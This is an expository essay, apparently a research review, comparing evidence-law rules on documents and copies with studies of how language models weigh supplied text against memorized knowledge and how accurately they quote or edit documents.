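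A calendar year has 365 days, but a model that "corrects" the contract's 360 to 365 gets the debt wrong, because the borrower agreed to have interest calculated using 360. A question about the world can therefore have its answer in a document. "How much interest do I owe?" does not mention the contract, but the contract fixes the amount unless some law overrides it. By contrast, if the lender's monthly statement says that the borrower has already paid $1,500, that is only a report, and bank records could prove it wrong.

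### An experiment that changed the task

Most experiments on context-memory conflict give a model a passage and a question it should answer from that passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the underlying facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them.

The researchers began with questions from two existing datasets, ConflictQA and WikiContradict, in which each question has at least two acceptable answers with a supporting passage for each. They asked each model the question in several wordings. They counted a fact as part of the model's memory only if the model gave the same answer every time and rejected the alternative. Each model therefore had its own set of test questions.

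The researchers then prepared three passages for each question. The first agreed with the model's answer. The second was a plausible contradiction, the dataset's own passage for a rival answer. The third was an implausible contradiction, which GPT-4o produced by rewriting the first passage. If a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

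There were five tasks:

1. Copy the sentence that answers the question from the passage.
2. Answer from the passage alone, even if it contradicts model memory.
3. Answer from model memory alone and treat the passage as a distraction.
4. Report both the passage's answer and the one from model memory.
5. Answer from two conflicting passages, with no instruction about which source to prefer.

In every task except copying, the models wrote an explanation and then chose from four options. The researchers used this format partly because they had found that memory could also sway a model used as a grader. They tested OpenAI's December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and five much smaller models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B, OLMo2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

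Contradictions hardly affected copying, but they lowered scores on the other tasks. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its memory. Given the copying results, finding the relevant sentence was probably not the models' main difficulty. Many of the extra errors may be overrides, where a model answers from memory instead of the passage, though the gap alone doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 chose the remembered answer rather than another wrong one.

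When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory alone, the errors ran the other way:

| Passage given to GPT-5.2 | Correct answers when told to use memory alone |
|---|---|
| Agrees with model memory | 89.2% |
| Plausible contradiction | 33.7% |
| Implausible contradiction | 71.8% |

A plausible passage therefore lowered the score by 55.5 points even though the model was supposed to ignore it. Sun and colleagues made the instructions stronger and weaker to test whether the models had misunderstood them. The overall scores changed, but the models still did better with agreeing passages than with contradictory ones.

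The 33.7 percent figure is good evidence that GPT-5.2 had trouble setting a passage aside, but weaker evidence that it adopted false claims. The plausible passages came from datasets whose answers people had checked, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the model's prior belief. A model that switched to the rival answer did not follow its instructions, but its answer may not have been false.

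When two passages conflicted, a good answer had to acknowledge both sides. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the rival passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scored 60.2 and 67.1. The larger model had no obvious advantage, but the two models answered different questions, so these scores don't prove that they are equally capable.

The researchers also tried making the plausible passages more persuasive. Adding an explanation of why the model's belief was wrong improved performance when the model was supposed to follow the passage, but hurt it when the model was supposed to use memory. Repeating the passage to reach the same length helped at least as much in the first case and hurt less in the second. When models still made mistakes, they tended to give the answer that appeared more often in the input.

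These results make it hard to recommend one level of trust for a model to place in its documents. GPT-5.2 lost accuracy by relying too little on the text in one task and too much in another, so making it rely more on the text in every task could reduce the first error but worsen the second. The evidence is limited because GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages, which may be unlike anything a user would supply. The study also tested only one leading commercial model, GPT-5.2, which was a year old by December 2026.

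### Which source should answer

The legal cases and the experiment both suggest that the source that should prevail depends on the question. A developer could apply this by having the model consider what the user is asking and what the document does.

| User's question | Role of the document | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|---|
| What notice period does this lease state? | Its wording is the subject of the question | The lease |
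| How much interest do I owe on this loan? | The contract fixes the amount | The contract, including its 360-day year |
| Did I pay in March? | A receipt records the payment | The receipt, checked against any bank records |
| What made the grooves on Phobos? | An article makes a claim about the world | The article and model memory, with any disagreement stated |

Evidence law is only a partial guide for models. Rogers could testify without the transcript in *Meyers* because he had been in the room. A model has learned most of what it knows about the world from text, so it is more like the immigration agent who had read a birth certificate. If a user supplies a meeting transcript and asks what a colleague promised, the question is about an event, and *Meyers* would let anyone who attended answer it from memory. The model did not attend, so it should answer from the transcript and say so if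 the transcript is unclear.

The exception for searches that find nothing also fits chatbots poorly. A witness may tell a court that she found no mention of pets in a set of leases, and the other side can question her about how she looked. If a user asks a chatbot whether a lease mentions pets and it answers "no", the user has no passage to check. The model might have missed a clause about "animals", or answered from its memory of standard leases. It would help if the model listed the sections it searched and quoted the clause closest to the subject.

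Rule 1004(d) is more useful because it gives a reason not to demand exact sourcing everywhere. If someone asks for help writing an email to a landlord and attaches the lease for background, the model can use the landlord's name without quoting the lease. But if the email says that the tenant is entitled to leave in thirty days, the notice clause is central and the model should check it.

Users often don't say which source they are asking about. "Is thirty days' notice enough?" might be about the lease the user supplied, local law, or both. When the answers differ, the model can give each one with its source. For example, it can say that the lease requires sixty days, but that if local law allows less, that may change what the tenant has to do.

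## When language models answer from memory instead of the supplied text

Early experiments disagreed about how often a language model answers from memory when the supplied text contradicts what it learned. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models ignored the document about 47 percent of the time in a 2021 study, but followed it about 96 percent of the time in a 2023 study by a different group. Much of the gap is explained by differences in how the two groups wrote their false documents.

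### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) gave models questions with passages in which they had replaced the correct answer with another name. Their main model was T5, which they trained to answer questions from passages using two datasets, Natural Questions and NewsQA. One passage originally said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

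They looked only at questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model kept the original answer and $p_s$ is the share in which it gave the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers. If a model keeps the original in 20 of 100 cases, gives the substitute in 50 and says something else in 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29 percent, rather than 20 percent.

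The 47 percent figure covers a wide range of results. Longpre and colleagues report that T5 went back to the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases after training on Natural Questions, and up to 75 percent after training on NewsQA. The model trained on Natural Questions had a memorization ratio of 29.5 percent on familiar questions, meaning those from its training set, and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as the model grew from 60 million parameters to 11 billion.

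Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models could tell when a name in a passage had been swapped. In one passage they altered this way, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." despite instructions to use the passage. The mention of the monument still pointed to the original city.

They therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first collected each model's closed-book answer and its reasons, then chose a rival answer for ChatGPT to support with made-up evidence. In one passage, the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma, a town in Mauritania, and the evidence included an official website and a royal palace. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after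 reading its own reasons.

When the 2023 version of ChatGPT read two such passages and none supporting its own answer, it kept that answer only 3.7 percent of the time, which fits the 96 percent figure. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9 percent of the time and Google's PaLM2 15.8 percent. Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models kept their own answers far more often. This is better evidence than comparing the 47 and 96 percent figures, because it uses the same models. It doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, though, since the fluent passages also contained invented evidence that the swapped ones lacked.

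The models relied on memory again when the input gave it some support. Given one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept the remembered answer 43.0 percent of the time and GPT-4 kept it 65.4 percent of the time. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4, but Llama2-7B's rate rose from 33.3 percent when the supporting passage came first to 82.8 percent when it came second.

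Both groups made up the conflicts they tested. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, instead took questions that the models had got wrong and gave them real passages containing the right answers. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Misreading was a larger problem, with Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B each switching to a different wrong answer in about 21 percent of cases.

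In the remaining overrides, the wrong answer the model remembered often appeared somewhere in the passage. For example, a passage about the Super Bowl named Coldplay as the main halftime act and Beyoncé as a guest, and a model that had guessed Beyoncé kept that answer. On Natural Questions, the remembered wrong answer appeared in the passage in 8.9 percent of all conflicts, but in 59.8 percent of those in which Llama2-7B did not change its answer. If leases work the same way, which nobody tested here, a clause giving the landlord thirty days to make repairs would make the altered lease riskier, because the "thirty" the model remembered would then appear in the text, but in the wrong clause.

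### Confidence and the size of the discrepancy

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the passage by different amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved dates by up to a century.

The further the passage's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model used it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the passage. It answered 30 mg when the passage gave that dose, and 45 mg when the passage gave that wrong but reasonable-looking dose. When the passage gave an absurd dose of 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg.

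The models also used the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of that answer. Each 10-point rise in that probability went with a fall in how often the model used the document's answer, ranging from about 1 point to 4.5 points across the cases.

The six models differed a lot when their memory was right and the document was wrong. GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49.0 percent and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. When only the document was right, all six kept their wrong answer from memory between 4.1 and 7.4 percent of the time.

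Wu and colleagues count every repetition of a wrong document as an error. But their standard prompt instructed the model to use the retrieved text to answer the question, which could reasonably mean reporting what the text says. If so, "45" is a correct report of an incorrect passage. It is false adoption only if the prompt was a request for the true answer. Their own tests show that the wording of the prompt matters. GPT-4 used the document less when invited to use its judgment than when instructed to keep strictly to the text, and the difference grew with its confidence.

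### One false sentence and five newer models

Jeripity Venkata's study, from May 2026, tested five newer models, three commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two with public weights (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). Even these are older than the leading models of December 2026. The 450 questions came from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, and most concerned creative works, such as who directed a film. Jeripity Venkata divided them into three groups of 150, from obscure to famous, by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

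For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it into a flat statement, such as "The director of [this film] is [that person]". That one sentence was the entire supplied source. Each model then faced four prompts:

1. The question alone, which gave the closed-book answer.
2. The false sentence followed by the question.
3. A reminder of what the model had said, then the false sentence and the question, all in one message.
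4. A conversation in which the model had already given its closed-book answer. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, supplied the false sentence and asked again.

The second and fourth prompts gave very different results:

| Model | Followed the false sentence alone | Followed it after answering: obscure subjects | Middle group | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
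| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

Over all 450 questions, Claude followed the supplied sentence 99.1 percent of the time, but only 85.1 percent once it had stated its own answer. Reminding a model of its answer did not have the same effect. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2 percent of the time when the user told it what it had said earlier, and 84.0 percent when its answer was part of the conversation. (The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's figure for famous subjects, but its results show that this figure is for obscure ones.)

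The last prompt also included a warning that a source disagreed, which may have caused some of the fall. DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer about a quarter of the time in that condition, so its low figures don't mean it kept its original answer in all the other cases.

To measure the effect of fame, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some other quantity. In outline,

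$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log(v + 1)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model follows the false sentence after stating its own answer, $v$ is the subject's monthly page views, $\alpha$ sets the model's general level and $\beta$ is the effect of fame. The fraction on the left is the odds, so a 95 percent chance means odds of 19 to 1. A negative $\beta$ means that models follow the sentence less often when the subject is better known, and it came out between −0.38 and −0.50 for all five.

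For Claude, $\beta$ was −0.39, so ten times as many page views would multiply the odds of following a false sentence by about 0.41. If Claude had a 95 percent chance of following a false sentence about a minor film, the chance would be about 89 percent for a film with ten times the page views and about 76 percent for one with a hundred times. The effect was doubtful for Gemini because it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis counted hedged answers as a separate outcome.

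Fame may matter because famous facts appear more often in training text, but models are also more likely to know those facts, and the regression did not separate the two. With no document, Claude answered only 52 percent of the questions correctly. So for nearly half of them, it had a wrong answer or no answer to weigh against the false sentence, and 99.1 percent can't be read as the rate at which Claude abandons something it knows.

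In a further test, Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 100 of the questions with the same false sentences and changed only the instruction. When told to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence almost every time. The other instruction told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1 percent of the time, Claude 7.6 percent, Gemini 11.8 percent, Llama 50.6 percent and DeepSeek 70.8 percent.

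Jeripity Venkata calls this the most powerful variable in the study, and the number supports that. But users should want most of the swing, since the two instructions set different tasks. The real failures are the false claims that models still repeat under the second instruction, as DeepSeek did about 70 percent of the time despite a warning. GPT-5.5's low rate may also depend on how weak the documents were, since Sun and colleagues found that its predecessor, GPT-5.2, was bad at ignoring plausible passages.

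All of these sources were single sentences with no author, date or surrounding text, so they were more like a stranger's remark than a lease. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that results from artificial conflicts do not transfer reliably to real search systems. A model that accepts a single sentence 99.1 percent of the time might still miss a changed number on page 14 of a contract, because it would have to find the number first.

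### Which earlier findings held up on 31 models

In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick tested how small models handled prompts containing false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, from four families whose weights anyone can download: GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3. There were 47,299 prompts about capitals and roughly 2,000 more about athletes, authors, companies and languages.

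Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. Across all the subjects, the rank correlation between size and use of memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model used memory more than every smaller one. This is partly because small models had less to remember. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single book's author without help. The smaller models almost never gave the remembered author after a false sentence, but this means little because they had no author to remember.

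The effect of fame was less consistent. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered answer was clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in ordinary text. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 was trained on far more text than Pythia, so it may have learned the facts about even obscure countries well. Or the researchers' word counts, which came from public text, may not match Qwen3's training data. If the first explanation is right, the effect might shrink as training sets grow, but Jeripity Venkata found it in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least for questions about films and books.

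Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, had no consistent effect on use of memory. On average, it lowered use of memory by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. On book authors alone, it lowered use of memory by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct.

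Phrasing had an even larger effect. When the false sentence was followed by the standard prompt, "What is the capital of Poland?" in a question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When it was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the same model gave the remembered capital 95.0 percent of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1 to 95.2 percent. Both wordings request the same information, unlike Jeripity Venkata's two instructions.

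Adding a fluent passage that supported the false claim made all 31 models follow the claim more often, as Xie and colleagues would have predicted. Adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells had mixed effects. It raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the claim from 29 to 93 percent, but lowered the rate for the smallest Ministral-3 base model by 38.8 points. Stating the false claim twice instead of once brought every Pythia model to at least 85 percent.

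To treat every model alike, Fouilhé and colleagues fed them all raw text, without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. They also allowed only ten tokens for an answer, too few for the reasoning models to reason. A 95-point swing under these conditions shows that one prompt can't characterize a model, but we can't infer from it how far a user's choice of words would move the same model in an ordinary chat.

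The wording of a claim also affects how persuasive it is to a model. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They kept only facts that a model had learned, to rule out ignorance as an explanation. Citing an authority made a claim more persuasive than average, while "might" and "my brother believes" made it less so, which is sensible. But the tone of an adult talking to a small child also made claims more persuasive, and "I've heard that" had no significant effect.

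### What happens inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is choosing its next token, and feed-forward blocks, which can store facts. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes two kinds of heads in the later layers. Memory heads bring in the answer learned in training, context heads bring in the document's answer, and a conflict arises where the two streams merge. Fouilhé and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they read off the leading answer at each layer, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

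The division into two kinds of heads is too simple, because a head's effect can change with the supplied text. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They ran the test once with a single false sentence about a capital and once with a fluent false passage. Of the four heads that mattered most in the sentence test, two had the opposite effect in the passage test. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the document's answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 points with the passage.

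Attention heads also interfered with each other. When Gemma-2b was given a fluent false passage, it assigned the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that a head's behaviour depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so removing one head changes what the others do. They then designed an intervention that accounts for this.

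To see why training would produce such heads, they analysed a toy network with two layers and one head in each. It had to learn two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. They proved that one second-layer head can do both tasks perfectly, and that in a simplified setting ordinary training produces such a head. Neither task conflicts with the other during training. The trouble starts when one input contains both a known subject and a word to copy. The network then gives the remembered answer if

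$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied word otherwise. $C_1$ is how strongly the head attends to the word in the text and $C_3$ how strongly it outputs that word, while $C_2$ and $C_4$ are the corresponding strengths for the subject and its remembered answer. Suppose $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both 2, $C_3$ is 1 and $C_4$ is 1.2. The left side is about 7.4 and the right about 8.9, so memory wins. Raising $C_1$ to 2.5 makes the left side about 12.2, and the text wins.

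Attention enters through an exponential, so a modest change in it can reverse the answer. That may be part of why phrasing has such large effects, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Their proof also supports the earlier point that nobody can exclude a model's memory the way a judge excludes testimony, because the toy network, at least, uses the same weights to read the text and recall the fact. A two-layer network and a model of about two billion parameters are much smaller than GPT-5.5, so the details may well differ there.

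### Would a court care about the same things?

The experiments show what makes models depart from a supplied source, but not whether each factor is a good reason to distrust a document. The last column of this table gives an answer for each factor, inferred from evidence law.

| Factor | Effect in the experiments | A good legal reason to distrust the document? |
|---|---|---|
| The text is incoherent | Xie and colleagues' models kept their memory more often when names did not fit the passage | Yes. It may be a sign of alteration |
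| The claim is far from the model's own answer | ClashEval's models used the document less | Sometimes. An absurd figure may be a mistake or a forgery, but it is still what the document says |
| The claim cites an authority, or is only someone's belief | Du and colleagues' models gave authorities more credit and beliefs less | Yes. Courts care how a speaker knows something |
| The model is confident of its own answer | ClashEval's models used the document less | No, if the issue is the document's contents |
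| The fact is famous | Most models used memory more, but the largest Qwen3 models did not | No, if the issue is the document's contents |
| The model has already given an answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less | No. The earlier answer is not evidence about the document |
| The remembered answer appears elsewhere in the text | Kortukov and colleagues' models kept wrong answers more often | No. It is a reason to read more carefully |
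| The user says which source to use | All five of Jeripity Venkata's models changed their answers, DeepSeek V3 least | No. It changes the question, not the document |
| The user phrases the same question differently | Use of memory changed by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B | No |
| The input repeats the claim | Pythia models followed it more | No. Repetition is not independent support, and its absence is no mark against a document |
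| The model is larger or has had different training | Larger models used memory more, and post-training had mixed effects | No. These are facts about the reader |

The more interesting of the two main mismatches concerns well-known facts, because the law does give them special treatment. Under Rule 201, a federal judge may accept a generally known fact without proof, so nobody has to call a witness to establish that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. But the rule only settles whether the fact is true. A party who wants to prove what a guidebook says about Poland still has to produce the guidebook, even if the facts in it are well known.

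A model may have learned a thirty-day clause that appears in thousands of copies of a standard lease very well, as it does a famous fact. If the findings about films and capitals carry over to contracts, models will be most likely to answer from memory instead of the text where the parties have changed the standard wording, which is also where a reader most needs the actual text.

Courts generally stop lawyers from asking their own witnesses leading questions because the wording can suggest the answer. A prompt such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" can be suggestive in a roughly similar way. The court controls the question but doesn't give a document less weight because a lawyer asked about it badly. A lease has the same notice period however the tenant words the question, so if a model reports thirty days for one wording and sixty for another, at least one answer is wrong.

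## Copies and quotations

A landlord can normally use a photocopy of a lease in court in place of the original. If a secretary has retyped the lease, the judge will normally refuse the typed version, even if every word is correct, unless the landlord has an accepted excuse for not producing the original.

Rule 1001(e), reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*, requires a duplicate to come from a "mechanical, photographic, chemical, electronic, or other equivalent process". A typist can skip a line, or type the "thirty" she usually sees where the page has "sixty". A photocopier may produce a smudge or lose a page, but it won't replace an unusual number with a common one. Because the definition concerns the process, a court doesn't have to proofread each copy before deciding whether it counts as a duplicate.

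Rule 1003 gives an opponent two ways to keep a duplicate out. The first is to raise a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Crushendo's *FRE 1003 When Copies Generally Admissible*, a study guide, gives the example of a photocopied lease whose signature page someone may have swapped. A photocopy reproduces a swapped page as faithfully as the real one, so it can't settle the dispute. The second is to show that using the duplicate would be unfair, for instance because it omits part of the document that the opponent needs. That was one worry in *Toho Bussan*, the 1959 case about account books in Japan.

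Public records are treated differently because a land registry can't keep sending its books to court. Under Rule 1005, a copy can qualify if an official certifies it or a witness compares it with the original. The method of copying doesn't matter, so even a handwritten copy can qualify. The Connecticut landowner who lost in 1814 with a certified copy of his deed would probably have won under this rule. American courts can therefore trust a copy either because it was made by a process that rarely introduces errors or because someone checked it against the original.

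### Electronic records in Canada

A computer makes a new copy of a file whenever it opens or sends one, so it is hard to say which version is the original. Canada's Parliament dealt with this in 2000 by adding section 31.2 to the *Canada Evidence Act* (1985). A party can satisfy the best evidence rule for an electronic document by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored it, or by relying on a presumption elsewhere in the Act. A printout also satisfies the rule if people have consistently relied on it as a record of the information, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

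So a landlord with a database of leases would show that the database works properly, instead of tracing the history of one file. Showing this doesn't make everything in the file admissible. In a 2013 article quoted by Criminal Notebook, a guide to Canadian criminal law, David Paciocco pointed out that these sections concern only the integrity of the document.

Courts may apply the test less strictly than its wording requires. A contributor to Slaw, a Canadian legal website, argues that the requirement is "completely" ignored in practice, even though faulty records software often loses or corrupts documents. This is one critic's experience and not a survey of cases, but a test of the system offers no protection if courts assume that the system works.

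### Rule 106 and the rest of the statement

An accurate copy of one sentence can still mislead. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord, "I left without giving sixty days' notice. You told me in May that thirty was enough." At trial, the landlord reads out only the first sentence.

Rule 106 lets the tenant require the landlord to introduce the second sentence too, if in fairness the jury ought to consider the two together. She doesn't have to wait for her turn to present evidence. This matters because a first impression can last, as Prettyman's dissent in *Meyers* suggested about a summary that the jury heard long before the transcript. But the rule entitles her to add only as much of the letter as fairness requires.

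Until recently, it was unclear whether a hearsay objection could keep out the missing part of a statement. The landlord may use the tenant's own words against her, but when she offers her earlier words to prove what the landlord told her, they are ordinarily hearsay. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 lets her complete the statement despite that objection. It also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements, as the committee note in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) explains. *2023 Amendment*, on the law school site Team Evidence, suggests that the change may not have been strictly necessary but resolves any confusion.

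### A model as a copyist

The comparison between these rules and language models is an inference from how the models work. When a chatbot quotes a lease, it usually writes the passage out again, token by token, using the same weights that encode the standard thirty-day clause, so its quotation is more like a secretary's typed copy than a photocopy. A program that copies the characters between two positions in the file and pastes them into the answer is more like a photocopier, though the user sees the same quotation marks in both cases.

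Length makes copying by hand riskier. If a model has a chance $\varepsilon$ of getting each token wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy of $T$ tokens is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 300-token clause contains no errors about 74 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token passage about 37 percent of the time.

Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, use this formula to explain why long copying tasks are hard, but accuracy in their tests fell even faster than a fixed error rate would predict. They asked 11 models with public weights to copy lists of long decimal numbers into computer code. With 100 numbers, 41 percent of 2,200 runs reproduced every number exactly. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was perfect in every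 run at 100 numbers, but its best run at 500 included only 271.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on answer length may have caused some of these failures. That wouldn't explain why the answers in more than half of the 500-number runs contained none of the numbers. However, few people need a chatbot to reproduce 500 decimals, and most contract clauses are much shorter.

### Copying from contracts, papers and code

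In a closer test in October 2026, Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave models a text and asked for an exact passage from it (*When Copying Is Hard*). The texts were contracts filed with the US securities regulator, medical and biological papers, Python code, and made-up security keys of random characters. An answer counted only if it matched the passage exactly, apart from harmless differences in spacing.

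| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.1% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 44 percent error rate on the contract task could come from more than misquotation. The model also had to find the right clauses, include their headings and numbering, stop in the right place and put everything into a structured format, and an error in any of these made the answer wrong. It copied random strings almost perfectly, and those are the hardest to reconstruct by guessing.

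The effects of further training support this reading. Training on 658 contract examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.3 to 96.5 percent, so the model had probably lacked knowledge of the task's conventions more than the ability to copy. The same kind of training on random strings raised Qwen3-4B's score only from 53.6 to 56.0 percent, which looks more like a real limit on copying.

Zhang and colleagues describe both kinds of error. In one random string, a model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". In another case, it stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure and left out the next one, about the control cells. A lawyer would recognize the second error as a Rule 106 problem, because the quotation ends too early.

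Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro was close to the leading models of 2026. The other two commercial models were small and cheap and dated from 2025, so we can't infer from the table how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would miscopy a clause.

### Famous texts with a word changed

None of those passages was chosen because a model might replace it with something more familiar. A model might do this with an altered famous text, because some models have memorized the usual version almost word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B can be made to reproduce the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Newer models also memorize short texts. All nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), including GPT-5.4, could finish a well-known riddle about something that speaks without a mouth.

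The most direct test comes from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winner, "Resisting Correction", had 7,344 examples. Each gave the model an instruction to repeat the input, some correct demonstrations, and then a sentence with something odd in it, such as a typo or a famous quotation with one word changed. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the odd word in the input and to the expected word. In one example, the input had "prios" and the alternative was "priors".

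Small models usually chose the word in the input, while larger ones more often chose the correction. The trend partly reversed in some of the largest models, but among the families tested, only DeepMind's Chinchilla did better at its largest size than at its smallest. Some models trained to follow instructions declined more steeply than models without that training, even though the instruction was simply to repeat the text. In a sample of at least 50 examples, people agreed with the intended answer every time.

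These results come from models from 2023 and earlier. The tests used a choice between two words, which is easier to score than a full quotation but less like real use. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) also found that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the contest's eleven tasks. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026. No one tested contracts this way either, but the worry is that an altered standard clause resembles an altered quotation.

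Scanned documents give a model another chance to correct the text. Some systems turn a scan into words with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Researchers have tested such models by scrambling text before turning it into an image, so that an accurate transcription has to keep the nonsense. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) did this with ancient Greek, changing the order of words in one test and the letters within them in another. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) warns that the knowledge of language that helps these models read may also lead them to rewrite imperfect text without saying so. A scan is like a photocopy, but the chatbot may receive a transcription of it, which can contain changes as a hand copy can.

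### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026), the best-known recent study of models damaging documents, examines editing rather than quotation. It introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each of the benchmark's 310 test cases starts from a real document and includes five to ten editing tasks.

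Each task is paired with its reverse. In one example, the researchers ask the model to split a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then to merge them back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a reference answer. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and compared the final document with the original. Each interaction was a fresh session, and the input included documents on related topics that the task did not require.

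The three best of the 19 models lost about 25 percent of the content on average:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
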